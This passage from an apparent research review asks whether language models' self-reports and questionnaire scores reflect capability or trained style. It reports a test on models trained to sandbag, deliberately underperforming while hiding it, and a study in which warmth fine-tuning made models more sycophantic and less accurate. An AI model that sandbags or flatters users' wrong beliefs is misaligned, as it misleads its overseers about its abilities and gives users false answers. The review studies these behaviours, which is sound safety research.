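The adapter's test on sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability, comes closest to a self-report about capability. The test included two models that other researchers had trained to sandbag and hide it. With the adapter, 33.0% of their answers described some form of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% of answers from comparable models that weren't sandbagging. The adapter failed to identify the tasks on which the two models sandbagged. Ten earlier detection methods had not reliably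 caught these models, so the signal is useful, but a single answer is unreliable.

### Whether a model predicts itself better than another model can

A model could describe itself accurately using only the evidence that anyone else has. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested for what they call privileged access, which is information a model has about itself that another model can't get by studying its behaviour.

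The researchers asked models to predict features of their own answers to hypothetical prompts. For example, a model had to predict whether the next number it gave in a sequence would be even or odd, or whether it would choose the option that makes more money in a business decision. The model had to predict immediately, without writing out any reasoning. The researchers compared each prediction with the model's answer to the actual prompt.

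Without special training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as a program that always guessed the most common answer. After GPT-4o was trained on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, its accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4% on sets of prompts it had not trained on.

In the main test, Llama 3.1 70B learned to predict its own behaviour, and GPT-4o learned to predict Llama's behaviour from the same number of examples. Llama was 17 percentage points more accurate, although GPT-4o was generally the stronger model. The researchers checked that GPT-4o had not simply needed more examples. They also found an advantage for self-prediction in other pairs of models.

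A second experiment changed a model's behaviour by fine-tuning it on another model's answers, without giving it new examples of self-prediction. Its predictions about itself followed its new behaviour. A model that had only memorised facts about its old behaviour would have kept predicting the old behaviour.

The models were poor at predicting features of long answers, such as stories, and GPT-4o couldn't reliably predict even the third word of its own output. Learning to predict short answers didn't improve the models' results on other tests of self-awareness.

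*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises a more basic objection. Two models trained on different data may differ in many ways, and one of those differences could explain why each finds its own answers easier to predict. A person who always orders tea might guess that everyone orders tea, and would be right about themselves without any introspection. One remedy is to compare models that are nearly identical. If A and B come from the same base model and differ only in some later training, then:

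privileged access = accuracy of A about A − accuracy of B about A

A positive difference would be more convincing here than between Llama and GPT-4o, because B shares nearly all of A's habits. Running the test in both directions would guard against one model being the better predictor. Binder and colleagues' second experiment answers part of the objection, since the model's predictions tracked a change in its own behaviour. But a model that generated an answer internally and based its guess on that would track the change as well. They suggest a similar mechanism, in which the model works out its answer internally and then reads off the feature the question is about. Whether that counts as introspection depends partly on how the term is defined.

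Later studies have tested whether models know their own internal states, instead of studying their answers. Lindsey inserted the pattern for a concept into a model's activity and asked whether it noticed anything. According to *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, models reported the concept about 20% of the time and never raised a false alarm in control runs. The interpretation is disputed. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) cites critical papers, including one by Lederman and Mahowald whose title calls this kind of introspection "content-agnostic". That would mean a model can detect that something is there without knowing what it is, which wouldn't be enough to fill in a questionnaire.

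Even on the most favourable reading, Binder and colleagues' results give little support to ordinary questionnaires. Their models needed thousands of examples before they could beat a simple guess, but models given questionnaires have had no such practice. Each question also concerned only one short answer. To rate the self-efficacy item about difficult problems, a model would have to summarise how it does across many long tasks, and self-prediction failed on long outputs.

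### Warmer replies and less accurate answers

Asking whether a score reflects a trained style or a capability assumes that training can change one without the other. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this assumption directly in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to be warmer while keeping the meaning and facts the same. They then fine-tuned five models, from Llama-8b to GPT-4o, on the warmer replies.

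The warm models made more mistakes on all four tests of factual accuracy.

| Test | Rise in error rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |

The average rise was 7.4 points. The abstract gives 10 to 30 points, which presumably describes particular models or conditions.

Warmth also made the models more sycophantic. When a user stated a wrong belief along with the question, the warm models had an error rate 11 points higher than the originals. The gap grew to 12.1 points when the user also expressed an emotion. Sycophancy explains only part of the increase in errors, because the gap was still 6.8 points, more than half of the largest, when the user expressed neither a wrong belief nor an emotion.

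Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Those models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but controlling for length only reduced the average effect to 7.0 points. Instructing a model to be warm had similar but weaker and less consistent effects. The two sets of rewritten replies may have differed in more than warmth, but it is hard to see what else would have produced such a consistent difference.

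The warm models did about as well as the originals on two standard tests of capability, one of general knowledge and one of mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. The other tests show that the same training made the remaining four models less likely to give correct answers. A researcher who ran only the two standard tests would have missed this and concluded that the training had changed only the style of those four models.

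Ibrahim and colleagues think warmth training changed how the models weigh accuracy against other aims more than it changed what they know. If so, the extra errors reflect disposition. The researchers don't know which features of a task bring out the errors. Answer format can't be the whole explanation, because the mathematics questions also required free-text answers. If a model can give the right answer but reliably doesn't when a sad user asks, a test result alone won't separate capability from style.

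If training a model in a response style also changes its accuracy, some of the style's effect on self-efficacy scores will come through accuracy. A regression that predicts those scores from both accuracy and assertiveness will attribute that part of the effect to capability.

Ibrahim and colleagues' method would suit the General Self-Efficacy Scale well, although they didn't give their models questionnaires. A researcher could give the scale to the original, warm and cold versions of the same model, and have each version rate how well it would do on the mathematics and medical questions. The warm version is about as good at mathematics as the original, so a higher self-rating there would come from the style training. It makes more mistakes on the medical questions, so its self-rating there should fall if it reflects performance.
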